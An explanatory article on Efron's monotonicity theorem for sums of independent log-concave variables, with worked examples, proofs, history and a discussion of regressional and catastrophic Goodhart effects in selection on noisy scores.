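# Efron's monotonicity theorem: when a higher noisy score means a higher expected true value

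## What does the theorem say?

Efron's monotonicity theorem, which the statistician Bradley Efron published in 1965, is a result in probability theory about what one can infer about independent random quantities from their sum. In the simplest case, someone sees a noisy score, which is a true value plus an independent error, and wants to estimate the true value. Efron proved that if the true value and the error both have log-concave distributions, the expected true value never falls as the score rises. Statisticians have used the theorem in work on measurement error, hypothesis testing and queues. It also bears on the more general question of how far one can trust an imperfect measure when choosing among many options.

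### Scores, true values and errors

Consider a seed company that grows several thousand new wheat varieties, each on one small plot for one season. The company wants varieties that yield well year after year, but it has only one harvest from each, and that harvest also depends on the soil in one corner of the field, the weather and the pigeons. Write V for the true value (the variety's long-run average yield, measured against some standard variety), X for the error, and U for the score:

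U = V + X

The company has to choose varieties based on U. Does keeping the ones with the highest U give it a higher V on average?

Whether a higher noisy score means a higher expected true value depends on the shape of the error's distribution. Suppose the errors in a crop trial are mostly small, but occasionally the fertiliser spreader jams and drops a double load on one plot. A good harvest is then a sign of a good variety, but an extremely large one is mainly a sign of a jammed spreader, so the variety's expected true value may well be lower than if the harvest had been merely good.

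Some notation makes this exact. A density is a curve whose area over any interval is the probability of landing in that interval; V has density f_V and X has density f_X. Independence means that knowing V does not change the probabilities for X, as when the company assigns varieties to plots by lot. The conditional expectation E[V | U = s] is the average true value among items whose score equals s, and m(s) is short for it. An item with true value v reaches the score s only if its error is exactly s − v. By independence, the density of that combination is f_V(v) f_X(s − v), so m(s) is the average of v with these products as weights:

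m(s) = ∫ v f_V(v) f_X(s − v) dv / ∫ f_V(v) f_X(s − v) dv

As s rises, f_V stays fixed and the mirror image of the error density shifts to the right. The theorem gives a condition under which this shift never lowers the expected true value.

### Log-concave densities

A density f is log-concave if its logarithm is a concave function, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph of log f never passes above the graph. Oudghiri (2020), in *Generalizations of Efron’s theorem*, writes this as an inequality that must hold for all x and y and every θ between 0 and 1:

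f(θx + (1 − θ)y) ≥ f(x)^θ · f(y)^(1−θ)

When θ = 1/2, the density at a midpoint must be at least the geometric mean of the densities at the two ends. Saumard and Wellner's (2014) survey, *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity*, uses the equivalent form f = exp(−φ), where φ is convex and is infinite wherever f is zero. φ = −log f is the potential of the density, written φ_V for the true value and φ_X for the error.

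For a picture, plot the density on paper with a logarithmic vertical axis. A log-concave density shows up as one hill whose slope never increases from left to right. The familiar bell curve becomes an upside-down parabola. (On ordinary paper the bell curve flares out at its skirts and so is not concave itself. Taking the logarithm removes the flare.)

The picture shows that the density f has a single peak or plateau, because a straight line joining two peaks would run above the graph at the dip between them. The density has no gaps for the same reason. Its tails are also light, because once log f begins to fall, it must keep falling at least as fast as a straight line, so f falls at least as fast as some exponential. Errors from a field with a jamming spreader break the rule, because the rare double loads add a second bump far to the right.

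### The theorem for a true value and an error

Let the true value V and the error X be independent, each with a log-concave density, and let m(s) be the expected value of V given that the score V + X equals s. If s₁ < s₂, then m(s₁) ≤ m(s₂), provided that both expectations exist. This conclusion requires only the error's density to be log-concave, but Efron's more general statements assume that both densities are.

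The theorem guarantees that m(s) never falls as s increases, but m(s) can stay constant. Let V be uniform between 0 and 1, and let X be an exponential variable with mean 1, which has density e^(−x) for positive x. Both densities are log-concave. For every score s above 1, the density of V given the score is proportional to e^v on the interval from 0 to 1, regardless of s. So m(s) stays at 1/(e − 1), about 0.58, and the expected true value is the same for a score of 20 as for a score of 2.

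V and X are interchangeable in the theorem, so the expected error E[X | U = s] also never falls as s rises. The two expectations add up to s. So when the score rises by one point, the expected true value rises by between zero and one point, and the expected error rises by the rest.

### The normal case

Normal distributions show how the point divides. Let V be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let X be normal with mean 0 and variance 4, so that the error varies twice as widely as the true value in standard deviations. Up to a constant, the weight on v at score s is

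exp(−v²/2) · exp(−(s − v)²/8)

Completing the square in v turns this into

exp(−(5/8)(v − s/5)²) · exp(−s²/10)

The second factor does not involve v. The first is a normal curve with its centre at s/5 and variance 4/5. Therefore

m(s) = s/5

For normal variables with mean zero, m(s) is s times the variance of V divided by the sum of the two variances. Here that gives m(s) = s × 1/(1 + 4) = s/5.

An item with a score of 5 has an expected true value of 1 and an expected error of 4. This is regression toward the mean, in which items with extreme scores have true values that are, on average, much closer to the mean. An item with a score of 10 has an expected true value of 2, which is also only a fifth of its score but is twice the expected true value at a score of 5. Regression toward the mean is therefore not a reason to distrust high scores altogether, since this shrinkage is compatible with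 monotonicity at every score.

The theorem is about averages, so an item with a higher score can still have a lower true value. Suppose two independent items have scores of 5 and 0. Given the scores, the difference between their true values is normal with mean 1 and variance 8/5, so the lower-scoring item has the higher true value about 21 percent of the time.

### The general forms

Efron's theorem applies to any function Ψ(V) that never falls as V rises, not just V itself. For any such function, E[Ψ(V) | U = s] never falls as s rises. If Ψ(V) equals 1 when V exceeds some level v and 0 otherwise, its expectation is the probability that V exceeds v. A higher score therefore gives at least as high a probability that V exceeds any given level. This means that the distribution of V at the higher score stochastically dominates the distribution at the lower score. In the normal example, the probability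 that V is positive is 50 percent at a score of 0, about 87 percent at 5 and about 99 percent at 10.

The function Ψ may also depend on both V and X, as long as it never falls when either one rises. This follows from the one-variable results for V and for X, as Saumard and Wellner (2017) explain in *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on R^2* with an argument about quantiles. For a fixed fraction u, let q(s) be the true value that a fraction u of the items with score s do not exceed. Stochastic dominance for V means that q(s) never falls as s rises. The corresponding error, s − q(s), is a quantile of X among the same items, so by dominance for X it never falls either. Ψ(q(s), s − q(s)) therefore never falls as s rises, and averaging over all fractions u shows that the expected value of Ψ at score s never falls either.

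In full generality the theorem concerns any number of variables. Let X₁, …, X_n be independent and log-concave, and let Φ be a function that never falls in any of its arguments. Then

E[Φ(X₁, …, X_n) | X₁ + … + X_n = s]

never falls as s rises. If a candidate's marks on four exam papers met these conditions, then the expected lowest mark, and the probability of passing all four papers, could never go down as the total went up. The step from two variables to many is an induction. One treats the sum of all the variables but the last as a single variable, which works because a sum of independent log-concave variables is again log-concave.

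Real scores often come in bands, and Efron derived a corollary for them. If we know only that the sum lies between a and a + b, the expectation of Φ still never falls when either a or b increases. Another corollary extends the theorem to cases where we also know that each variable lies in its own fixed interval.

There is a version for whole-number variables too. Write p_k for the probability of the value k. The counterpart of log-concavity is

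p_k² ≥ p_{k−1} · p_{k+1} for every k

Two fair dice satisfy the theorem's condition and give an example of the general theorem that is easy to check by hand. Let Φ be the larger of the two dice. Its average is 1 when the total is 2, 3.5 when the total is 5, 5 when the total is 7, and 6 when the total is 11 or 12, and it never falls as the total rises.

The inequality is enough only if the possible values are also consecutive integers, a condition that neither Oudghiri nor Saumard and Wellner state. Let V be a fair die and let X be 0 or 6 with equal probability. No two possible values of X are two apart, so the right-hand side of the inequality is always zero and X satisfies it. Yet a score of 6 can come only from V = 6 and a score of 7 only from V = 1, so the higher score means a lower true value. Densities do not have this problem because the definition already excludes gaps.

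The theorem applies to single numbers. Saumard and Wellner report that its natural analogue for vectors is false, even for normal variables, if the covariances of the two vectors differ enough.

### Where the theorem came from

Efron received a doctorate from Stanford in 1964 under Rupert Miller, according to the author's note to Efron (1978). The theorem appeared a year later in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics*, in an eight-page paper with the title "Increasing properties of Pólya frequency functions". The name in the title comes from an older theory, which goes back to George Pólya and Isaac Schoenberg. Take n numbers a₁ ≤ … ≤ a_n and another n numbers b₁ ≤ … ≤ b_n, and make a square table whose entry in row i and column j is f(a_i − b_j). If the determinant of this table is never negative, whatever the numbers, then f belongs to the class PF_n. For n = 2 the condition is

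f(a₁ − b₁) · f(a₂ − b₂) ≥ f(a₁ − b₂) · f(a₂ − b₁)

and the functions that satisfy it are exactly the log-concave ones. Schoenberg set out the basic properties of these functions in 1951. Statisticians were using them well before Efron's paper: Karlin, Proschan and Barlow (1961), in *Moment Inequalities of Pólya Frequency Functions*, for example, derived inequalities for the moments of such densities.

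Oudghiri calls Efron's title "a bit misleading" because it suggests results about the whole series of classes, while the paper deals only with log-concave distributions, the case n = 2. But the theorem also applies to more distributions than a strict reader of the title would expect, since a Pólya frequency function in the strictest sense has to pass the determinant test for every n, which is a stricter condition than log-concavity.

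Oudghiri then proved a result that fits the title better. It applies to n functions φ₁, …, φ_n for which the table of values φ_i(x_j) never has a negative determinant when the points x_j are in increasing order. If V and X are independent with PF_n densities, the n functions of s given by E[φ_i(V) | U = s] have the same property. When n = 2, φ₁ equals 1 everywhere, and φ₂ is any function that never decreases, this gives Efron's result for a function of V.

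Saumard and Wellner list later applications of the theorem in queueing theory, economics, combinatorial probability and statistical testing. Daduna and Szekli (1996), in *A queueing theoretical proof of increasing property of Polya frequency functions*, used queueing theory to prove the theorem for non-negative variables. The application closest to the seed company's problem is regression with measurement error. Suppose a response rises on average with V, but a researcher can record only V + X. Hwang and Stefanski (1994) used Efron's theorem to show that the average response never falls as the recorded value rises, if V and the error X are independent and both log-concave.

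### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Anyone who selects on a score relies on the regularity between the score and the true value. "Goodhart's law" is now a general name for the ways this reliance can fail, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them.

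The simplest variant of Goodhart's law is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on a score also selects for its error. Manheim and Garrabrant model the score as a goal plus normal noise, as in the example above. They point out that at high scores the true value predictably falls short of the score, but that items above a high threshold still have a higher expected true value than items in general. In their view, only an exact metric avoids the shortfall.

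One can dispute whether this should be named after Goodhart. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that in the regressional case the regularity between U and V does not break down at high scores. The normal example supports this, since m(s) = s/5 is as accurate at a score of 10 as at a score of 1. A seed company that knows the factor of one fifth can correct its forecasts and keep choosing the top scorers.

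Collapse is a much worse outcome, which the literature calls catastrophic Goodhart. It means that the expected true value of the selected items returns to the unselected average E[V] as selection becomes extreme. If the company keeps only items with a score of at least t, collapse means that

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

so that at the limit the company does no better than if it had picked varieties out of a hat. (Manheim and Garrabrant use the word "collapse" more broadly, for any breakdown of the relationship between goal and proxy.) For collapse to happen, m(s) has to come back down after rising, and log-concave error rules that out. In the normal example the average true value above the threshold is one fifth of the average score above it. Regressional Goodhart is therefore present at every threshold, with error making up four fifths of the average selected score, but the expected true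 value of the selected items is always at least t/5 and grows without limit as the company raises t.

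## Why is it true?

The proof relies on a property of log-concave errors: the larger an error is, the less likely a slightly larger one is by comparison. For the normal error with variance 4 from the earlier example, an error of 1 has about 88 percent of the density of an error of 0. An error of 5 has about 32 percent of the density of an error of 4, and an error of 9 has about 12 percent of the density of an error of 8.

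Suppose a good wheat variety has a true value of 5 and a mediocre one has a true value of 1. A score of 5 requires no error for the good variety and an error of 4 for the mediocre one. A score of 6 requires errors of 1 and 5. Raising the score from 5 to 6 therefore reduces the error density to 88 percent of its previous value for the good variety, and to 32 percent for the mediocre one. The odds favouring the good variety over the mediocre one are thus about 2.7 times as high among plots that scored 6 as among plots that scored 5, however common each variety is. The proof shows that a higher score shifts the odds towards the higher true value for every pair of true values and every pair of scores, and then uses this to derive the result about averages.

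### From log-concavity to a rising ratio

Take two true values v < w and two scores s₁ < s₂. The claim about the odds is

f_X(s₁ − v) · f_X(s₂ − w) ≥ f_X(s₂ − v) · f_X(s₁ − w)

The left-hand side pairs the lower true value with the lower score and the higher true value with the higher score. The right-hand side swaps the two scores.

Four errors appear here. The smallest is s₁ − w, which takes the better variety to the lower score, and the largest is s₂ − v, which takes the worse variety to the higher score. The errors on the left-hand side lie between these two. (For the two wheat varieties, the outer errors are 0 and 5 and the inner ones are 4 and 1.) To say exactly where the inner errors lie, let

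θ = (w − v) / ((w − v) + (s₂ − s₁))

which is a number between 0 and 1. A line of algebra confirms that

s₁ − v = (1 − θ)(s₁ − w) + θ(s₂ − v)

s₂ − w = θ(s₁ − w) + (1 − θ)(s₂ − v)

so each inner error is a weighted average of the outer ones, with the weights swapped. The definition of log-concavity applies to exactly this situation, and gives

f_X(s₁ − v) ≥ f_X(s₁ − w)^(1−θ) · f_X(s₂ − v)^θ

f_X(s₂ − w) ≥ f_X(s₁ − w)^θ · f_X(s₂ − v)^(1−θ)

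Multiply the two lines together. On the right, the exponents of each density add up to 1, and the claim follows.

Dividing the claim by f_X(s₁ − v) · f_X(s₁ − w) puts it in a form that statisticians use more often. The ratio

f_X(s₂ − v) / f_X(s₁ − v)

never falls as v rises. This property is the monotone likelihood ratio. (Where f_X is zero the ratio may have no value, but the inequality between products still holds.)

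Conversely, if the ratio never falls, the error density is log-concave. Choose v and w so that w − v = s₂ − s₁. The two inner errors then coincide at the midpoint of the outer ones, so the square of the density at a midpoint is at least the product of the densities at the ends. For a continuous density, this implies log-concavity. Saumard and Wellner's 2014 survey states the equivalence for densities in general, so when the error is additive and independent, assuming log-concave error is the same as assuming a monotone likelihood ratio.

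### From the ratio to the average

Among items with score s, the density of V is

p(v | s) = f_V(v) f_X(s − v) / f_U(s)

where f_U(s) is the density of the score itself, the constant that makes the total area equal to 1. Compare this density at two scores by dividing one by the other:

p(v | s₂) / p(v | s₁) = [f_U(s₁) / f_U(s₂)] · [f_X(s₂ − v) / f_X(s₁ − v)]

The density of the true value has cancelled. The first bracket does not involve v, and the second never falls as v rises, so the whole ratio never falls either.

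Both densities have a total area of 1, so the ratio cannot be above 1 everywhere or below 1 everywhere. Since it never falls, it can pass from below 1 to above 1 only once. So there is some true value c below which items are no more common at the higher score than at the lower one, and above which they are at least as common. In the normal example, the ratio for scores of 5 and 0 is exp(1.25v − 0.625), which passes 1 at v = 0.5, halfway between the two expected true values of 0 and 1.

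A single crossing at c is enough for stochastic dominance. For any v up to c, the area to the left of v is no larger under p(· | s₂) than under p(· | s₁), because the s₂ curve is no higher there. For any v above c, the area to the right of v is at least as large under p(· | s₂), because the s₂ curve is at least as high there. In both cases, the probability that V exceeds v is at least as high at s₂ as at s₁.

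The expected true value then rises too, and one can see this in a single line. The difference p(v | s₂) − p(v | s₁) has a total area of zero, so subtracting the constant c from v makes no difference to the integral:

m(s₂) − m(s₁) = ∫ (v − c) · [p(v | s₂) − p(v | s₁)] dv

Both factors are at most zero to the left of c and at least zero to the right, so their product is never negative and m(s₁) ≤ m(s₂). The same argument works for any function Ψ that never decreases, with Ψ(v) − Ψ(c) in place of v − c.

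The proof also shows when the expected true value stays the same as the score rises. If the logarithm of f_X is a straight line over the relevant errors, the likelihood ratio is constant in v, so the distribution of true values is the same at each score. In the example with the exponential error, m(s) stayed at 0.58 for every score above 1 because the exponential density falls by the same factor from 9 to 10 as from 2 to 3.

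*Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Xie, 2026) gives nearly the same ratio argument, as far as the stochastic dominance step. In its setting, an economist has a noisy estimate for each of many teachers, hospitals or neighbourhoods, and wants an interval for each that is likely to contain the true effect. The ends of the interval are quantiles of the true effect V given the estimate, so dominance means that neither end moves down when the estimate goes up.

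### The true value can have any distribution

Efron assumed that both densities were log-concave, but the ratio argument needs this only for the error, because f_V cancels before log-concavity is used. If the error X is independent of the true value V and has a log-concave density, then m(s) never decreases, even if the distribution of V has several peaks or heavy tails.

Saumard and Wellner (2017) point this out in a remark in the middle of a proof. Xie states the result for an arbitrary distribution of true effects. Liang (2022) makes the same observation about an unknown quality and a noisy signal of it in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a set of graduate lecture notes. Hwang and Stefanski (1994), in *Monotonicity of regression functions in structural measurement error models*, credit both Lehmann (1966) and Efron with sufficient conditions for monotonicity.

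The true value V need not have a density either; it can take only two values, for example. Liang gives a proof, after the economist Paul Milgrom (1981), that uses the odds, at score s, that V is above a fixed level v* rather than at or below it. These odds are the sum or integral of f_X(s − w) over true values w above v*, divided by that of f_X(s − v) over true values v up to v*, with both weighted by how common the true values are. For each pair of w and v, f_X(s − w)/f_X(s − v) never falls as s rises. Summing or integrating over all w and then over all v preserves this, so the odds never fall.

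There is also no trouble about whether m(s) exists. A log-concave density falls off at least exponentially on both sides, so the product of v and f_X(s − v) stays bounded however large v becomes. The expected true value at a given score is therefore finite even if V has such heavy tails that it has no mean of its own, provided the score is one that can occur. (An average over all scores above a threshold is another matter. There a finite mean for V is a sensible thing to require.)

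Suppose, for example, that the company's varieties come in equal numbers from two families, one with a true value of −3 and the other with a true value of 3, and that the error is again normal with variance 4. Nothing about this V is log-concave. The odds in favour of the better family at score s are e^(1.5s), and so

m(s) = 3 · tanh(3s/4)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that climbs from −1 to 1. The expected true value is 0 at a score of 0, about 1.9 at a score of 1 and about 2.7 at a score of 2, and it keeps rising towards 3.

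Without a log-concave V, the company loses the other half of Efron's result, which guarantees that the expected error doesn't fall as the score rises. Between scores of 0 and 1, the expected true value rises by 1.9 points, which is more than the score does, so the expected error has to fall, from 0 to about −0.9. At a score of 0, the two families are equally likely, and their errors of 3 and −3 cancel. At a score of 1, the variety is probably from the better family, with a negative error. The fall in expected error doesn't matter if the company only needs to know whether a higher score means a higher expected true value.

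Xie argues that knowing in advance that the quantiles of V rise with the score does not improve the rate at which estimates of them converge when f_V is unknown. With normal error, the quantiles rise for every possible f_V, so knowing this rules out no f_V. The best achievable rate remains extremely slow, with the estimation error shrinking like an inverse power of the logarithm of the sample size.

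### A check by hand

The smallest interesting case needs no calculus. Let V be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let X be 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂. A score of 0 is possible only if V = 0, and a score of 3 only if V = 1. A score of 1 arises either from V = 1 with no error or from V = 0 with an error of 1, so

m(1) = p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

and in the same way

m(2) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

Here is m(s) for three different errors, all symmetric around 1:

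| Score | Error probabilities 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | Error probabilities 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Error probabilities 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When errors of 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the expected true value rises steadily with the score. When the probabilities are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, it rises sharply, falls and then rises sharply again. An error of 1 is now rare, so a score of 1 most likely comes from a true value of 1 and an error of 0, while a score of 2 most likely comes from a true value of 0 and an error of 2. The item with the lower score is therefore the better choice of the two, because its expected true value is higher.

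To find the inequality that broke, write out m(1) ≤ m(2) and multiply through by both denominators:

p₀(p₁ + p₂) ≤ p₁(p₀ + p₁)

The term p₀p₁ appears on both sides. What remains is

p₀ · p₂ ≤ p₁²

This inequality is the whole-number version of log-concavity. It holds for the well-behaved error, where 0.0625 ≤ 0.25, but fails for the badly behaved error, where 0.2025 > 0.01. For the even error, both sides equal 1/9, so m(s) is flat between scores of 1 and 2.

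Errors can have a large variance without making m(s) fall. The third column has the largest variance of the columns, but it is only 0.9. An error spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 10 has a variance of 10 and makes the score nearly useless, yet m(s) never falls. The expected true value is 0 at the lowest score, 1/2 at every score in between and 1 at the highest score.

The example also gives an easy way to see that the distribution of V is irrelevant. Suppose that only one item in a hundred has V = 1. The odds in favour of V = 1 are then p₀/p₁ times 1/99 at a score of 1, and p₁/p₂ times 1/99 at a score of 2. The factor of 1/99 affects both scores equally and cannot change which is larger. With the badly behaved error, about 4.3 percent of the items that score 1 are good, and about 0.2 percent of those that score 2. (Milgrom's argument, as Liang presents it, also uses a V with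 two equally likely values to prove a converse: dominance for every possible V forces the likelihood ratio to be monotone.)

### The slope as a covariance

A second proof gives a formula for the slope of m(s). It uses the potential φ_X = −log f_X, which is convex when the error is log-concave. Suppose for now that the potential is smooth. Since f_X = exp(−φ_X), the derivative of the error density is

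f_X′(x) = −φ_X′(x) f_X(x)

Recall that m(s) is a fraction with ∫ v f_V(v) f_X(s − v) dv on top and f_U(s) = ∫ f_V(v) f_X(s − v) dv underneath. Differentiating either integral with respect to s brings down a factor of −φ_X′(s − v) inside it. Divided by f_U(s), the derivative of the top is −E[V φ_X′(X) | U = s], and the derivative of the bottom is −E[φ_X′(X) | U = s]. The quotient rule combines them into

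m′(s) = −E[V φ_X′(X) | U = s] + E[V | U = s] · E[φ_X′(X) | U = s]

which is minus a covariance:

m′(s) = −Cov(V, φ_X′(X) | U = s)

We still need the sign of the covariance. Among items with the same score s, a higher true value V means a lower error X, because the two add up to s. Since φ_X is convex, its derivative never rises as X falls. So φ_X′(X) falls or stays the same as V rises, and the covariance of the two should be zero or negative.

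Saumard and Wellner's survey makes this rigorous by symmetrisation. Draw a second item independently from among those with the same score s, and call its true value V* and its error X*. Expanding the product shows that

E[(V − V*) · (φ_X′(X) − φ_X′(X*)) | U = U* = s] = 2 Cov(V, φ_X′(X) | U = s)

If V is larger than V*, then X is smaller than X*, and φ_X′(X) is at most φ_X′(X*). If V is smaller, these inequalities reverse. The product inside the expectation is therefore never positive, so the covariance is never positive either, and m′(s) ≥ 0. Again, the argument places no condition on f_V.

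For the normal error with variance 4, the potential is x²/8 plus a constant, and its derivative is x/4. With the score fixed, X is s − V, so the formula reduces to

m′(s) = Var(V | U = s) / 4

In the example where V is also normal, the variance of V at every score is 4/5, so the slope is 1/5, which agrees with m(s) = s/5. For the two families of wheat, V is equally likely to be −3 or 3 at a score of 0, so its variance there is 9 and the slope is 9/4. The slope is greatest at this score because the company is most uncertain about V there.

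The derivatives in the formula need care at kinks and edges. In the earlier example with exponential error and V uniform between 0 and 1, the potential is φ_X(x) = x for positive x, so its derivative is 1 for every error that can occur. The covariance of anything with a constant is zero, so the formula gives an m(s) that is flat everywhere. In fact, m(s) is flat only above a score of 1, and it rises from 0.27 at a score of 0.5 to 0.58 at a score of 1. The formula omits this rise because the potential jumps to infinity at x = 0. An exponential error cannot be negative, so an item that scores 0.5 cannot have a true value above 0.5, and raising the score allows higher true values.

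The remedy is to smooth the error. Add to X an independent normal variable with a tiny variance. The density of the sum is smooth and positive everywhere, and it remains log-concave, so the covariance argument applies and the probability that V exceeds any given level never falls as the score rises. Then let the tiny variance shrink to zero. The probabilities converge to those for the original error, and an inequality that holds at every stage also holds in the limit. (The step relies on the fact that adding a normal variable preserves log-concavity. One can derive this from the ratio argument, which needs no derivatives, so there is no circle.)

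Saumard and Wellner's 2017 paper goes further and gives a formula for the whole distribution of V. Write F_s(v) for the probability that V is at most v, given a score of s, and let

K_s(v, w) = F_s(min(v, w)) − F_s(v) F_s(w)

Then for smooth potentials

d/ds P(V > v | U = s) = ∫ K_s(v, w) φ_X″(s − w) dw

K_s is never negative, because the smaller of two probabilities is at least as large as their product. The second derivative φ_X″ measures how sharply the error's potential curves upwards, and log-concavity means that it is never negative either. So the probability that V exceeds v never falls as the score increases, and any rise comes from the curvature of the error's potential. This holds for any distribution of V, because that distribution affects the result only through K_s. Saumard and Wellner obtain the formula from an identity for covariances that goes back to Hoeffding (1940), and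 they use a more general version of it when V and X are dependent.

### Functions of both the true value and the error

The argument so far has not used the log-concavity of V. That assumption becomes necessary when the function Ψ(V, X) also depends on the error. For example, if the company sells this year's harvest before it sells any seed, its profit rises with both the variety's long-run yield and this plot's luck.

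The earlier argument about quantiles handles this case. With q_u(s) for the quantile of V at the fraction u, given a score of s, it rests on the formula

E[Ψ(V, X) | U = s] = ∫₀¹ Ψ(q_u(s), s − q_u(s)) du

and needs both entries of the pair never to fall as s rises. For the first entry, the log-concavity of X is enough. For the second, one exchanges the roles of the variables: X becomes the quantity of interest and V becomes the "error", so V has to be log-concave as well.

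In the fully normal example, the 90th percentile of V at a score of 5 is about 2.15, and the matching error is about 2.85. At a score of 10, both are higher, at 3.15 and 6.85. In the example with two families of wheat, the error can fall as the score rises. At a score of 0, half the items come from the worse family, so for u = 0.4, q_u is −3 and the matching error is 3. At a score of 1, only about 18 percent do, so q_u is 3 and the error is −2. If Ψ depends mostly on the error, its expectation will fall.

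At a given score s, a higher true value goes with a lower error, so a true value at the 90th percentile belongs with an error at the 10th. The formula in Saumard and Wellner's 2017 paper takes both quantiles at the same fraction u, and such pairs do not in general add up to s. The proof works as intended if one of the two quantiles is taken at 1 − u instead.

Their 2014 survey also contains a proof that treats both variables at once. If everything is smooth, the same kind of differentiation as before gives

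d/ds E[Ψ(V, X) | U = s] = E[∂Ψ/∂V | U = s] − Cov(Ψ(V, X), φ_V′(V) | U = s)

where ∂Ψ/∂V is the rate at which Ψ rises with V while X stays fixed. This time the danger is that the covariance might be large. Saumard and Wellner bound it with an inequality from Menz and Otto (2013), which belongs to a family of results named after Herm Brascamp and Elliott Lieb. The covariance is at most E[∂Ψ/∂V | U = s] multiplied by the largest value of

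φ_V″(v) / (φ_V″(v) + φ_X″(s − v))

When both potentials are convex, this fraction is never more than 1, so the covariance cannot outweigh the first term.

For Ψ = V the formula becomes m′(s) = 1 − Cov(V, φ_V′(V) | U = s), which gives the same slope as the earlier covariance formula but uses the potential of the true value instead of that of the error. If V is log-concave, φ_V′(V) never decreases as V increases, so the covariance is not negative and the expected true value rises by at most one point for each point of score. In the wheat example it could rise by almost two points because the true values, which came from two families, were not log-concave.

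### More than two variables

Extending the theorem to many variables relies on the fact that the sum of two independent log-concave variables is log-concave. This fact is also useful by itself, since many errors are sums of smaller ones. Ibragimov proved it in 1956, nearly a decade before Efron's paper, but it also follows from the theorem for two variables.

The derivation that Oudghiri gives uses no derivatives. Assume that f_X is positive everywhere, and let b be a positive number. Shifting the score by b inside the integral for f_U leads to the identity

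f_U(s − b) / f_U(s) = E[f_X(X − b) / f_X(X) | U = s]

Since X is log-concave, the ratio f_X(x − b)/f_X(x) never falls as x rises, which is the monotone likelihood ratio property again. The right-hand side is therefore the conditional expectation of a nondecreasing function of X. Efron's theorem for X, which requires V to be log-concave, implies that this expectation never falls as s rises. The ratio on the left therefore never falls either, so the density of the sum has a monotone likelihood ratio and is log-concave.

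This also settles the point left over from the smoothing step. In the identity, X is now the normal variable, whose density is positive everywhere, and V is the log-concave variable that needs smoothing.

For smooth densities there is a shorter formula, which Saumard and Wellner's survey uses:

φ_U′(s) = E[φ_X′(X) | U = s]

The slope of the sum's potential at score s is the average slope of the error's potential given that score. In the normal example, φ_X′(X) is X/4 and the expected error at score s is 4s/5, so the average is s/5, which is the correct slope for a normal score with variance 5. In general, the theorem implies that this average never falls as s rises, so φ_U is convex.

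Now take n independent log-concave variables X₁, …, X_n and a function Φ that never falls in any of them. Suppose that the theorem already holds for n − 1 variables. Let T be the sum of all the variables except the last, and define

Λ(t, x) = E[Φ(X₁, …, X_n) | T = t, X_n = x]

In the example of the four exam papers, Λ could be the probability that a candidate passes every paper, given a total of t on the first three and a mark of x on the fourth. Averaging in two stages gives

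E[Φ(X₁, …, X_n) | X₁ + … + X_n = s] = E[Λ(T, X_n) | T + X_n = s]

The right-hand side involves only two variables, T and X_n, which are independent. T is log-concave because it is a sum of independent log-concave variables. We still need to check that Λ never falls in either argument. With x fixed, Φ is a function of the other n − 1 variables, so Λ never falls as t rises, by the theorem for n − 1 variables. With t fixed, raising x does not change the distribution of the other variables, because they are independent of X_n, and Φ never falls in its last argument. The theorem for two variables then completes the induction.

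As before, the requirement is weaker if the function depends on only one variable. For E[Ψ(X₁) | X₁ + … + X_n = s], we can treat X₁ as the true value and the sum of the other variables as the error. The other variables have to be log-concave, but X₁ can have any distribution.

### Higher-order Pólya frequency functions

Oudghiri's extension of the theorem to the classes PF_n has a proof of its own, and it is instructive even for n = 2. The task is to show that if functions g₁, …, g_n satisfy the determinant condition described earlier, then their conditional expectations E[g_i(V) | U = s_j] do too. Each expectation is an integral divided by f_U(s_j). An identity that goes back to Andréief (1883) turns a determinant of integrals into one integral over n variables. After one collects the terms that differ only in the order of those variables, the determinant equals a positive factor times

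∫ f_V(v₁) ⋯ f_V(v_n) · det[g_i(v_j)] · det[f_X(s_j − v_i)] dv₁ ⋯ dv_n

where the integral runs over v₁ < … < v_n. The densities of V are not negative, the first determinant is not negative by assumption, and the second is not negative because X is in PF_n. Oudghiri assumes that V is in PF_n as well, but the proof never uses it.

For n = 2, with g₁ equal to 1 and g₂(v) = v, the result is an exact formula for the difference between two expected true values:

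m(s₂) − m(s₁) = 1/(f_U(s₁) f_U(s₂)) · ∫∫ (w − v) f_V(v) f_V(w) · [f_X(s₁ − v) f_X(s₂ − w) − f_X(s₂ − v) f_X(s₁ − w)] dv dw

where the integral runs over all pairs with v < w. The square bracket is the left-hand side minus the right-hand side of the inequality for two wheat varieties. Each pair of true values contributes according to how far apart the two values are, how common they are and how much the higher score shifts the odds between them. If the error is log-concave, no pair contributes a negative amount.

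The case n = 3 applies to convex functions. Let g₁ = 1, let g₂(v) = v and let g₃ be convex. These three functions satisfy the determinant condition, so for an error in PF₃ their conditional expectations do too. This means that the plot of E[g₃(V) | U = s] against m(s) lies on a convex curve. A normal error belongs to PF_n for every n, so this holds for normal errors and any distribution of V for which the expectations exist. In the running example, V is also normal. Taking g₃(v) = v² gives E[V² | U = s] = m(s)² + 4/5, so the curve is a parabola.

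## Which common distributions are log-concave?

The expected true value never falls as the score rises if the error's density is log-concave. When the density has a formula, one can usually check that it is log-concave by differentiating its logarithm twice.

### The second-derivative test

Suppose that f is positive on an interval and zero outside it, and that log f has a second derivative throughout the interval. Then f is log-concave exactly when

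(log f)″(x) ≤ 0 for every x in the interval

The constant that makes the area under f equal to 1 doesn't affect log-concavity, because it becomes an added constant in log f and vanishes on differentiation. However, f must be positive on a single interval. If a density is flat between 0 and 1 and between 2 and 3, and zero elsewhere, the second derivative of log f is zero wherever f is positive, but the gap means f is not log-concave.

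For a normal error with standard deviation σ, log f(x) is −x²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so

(log f)″(x) = −1/σ²

which is negative everywhere.

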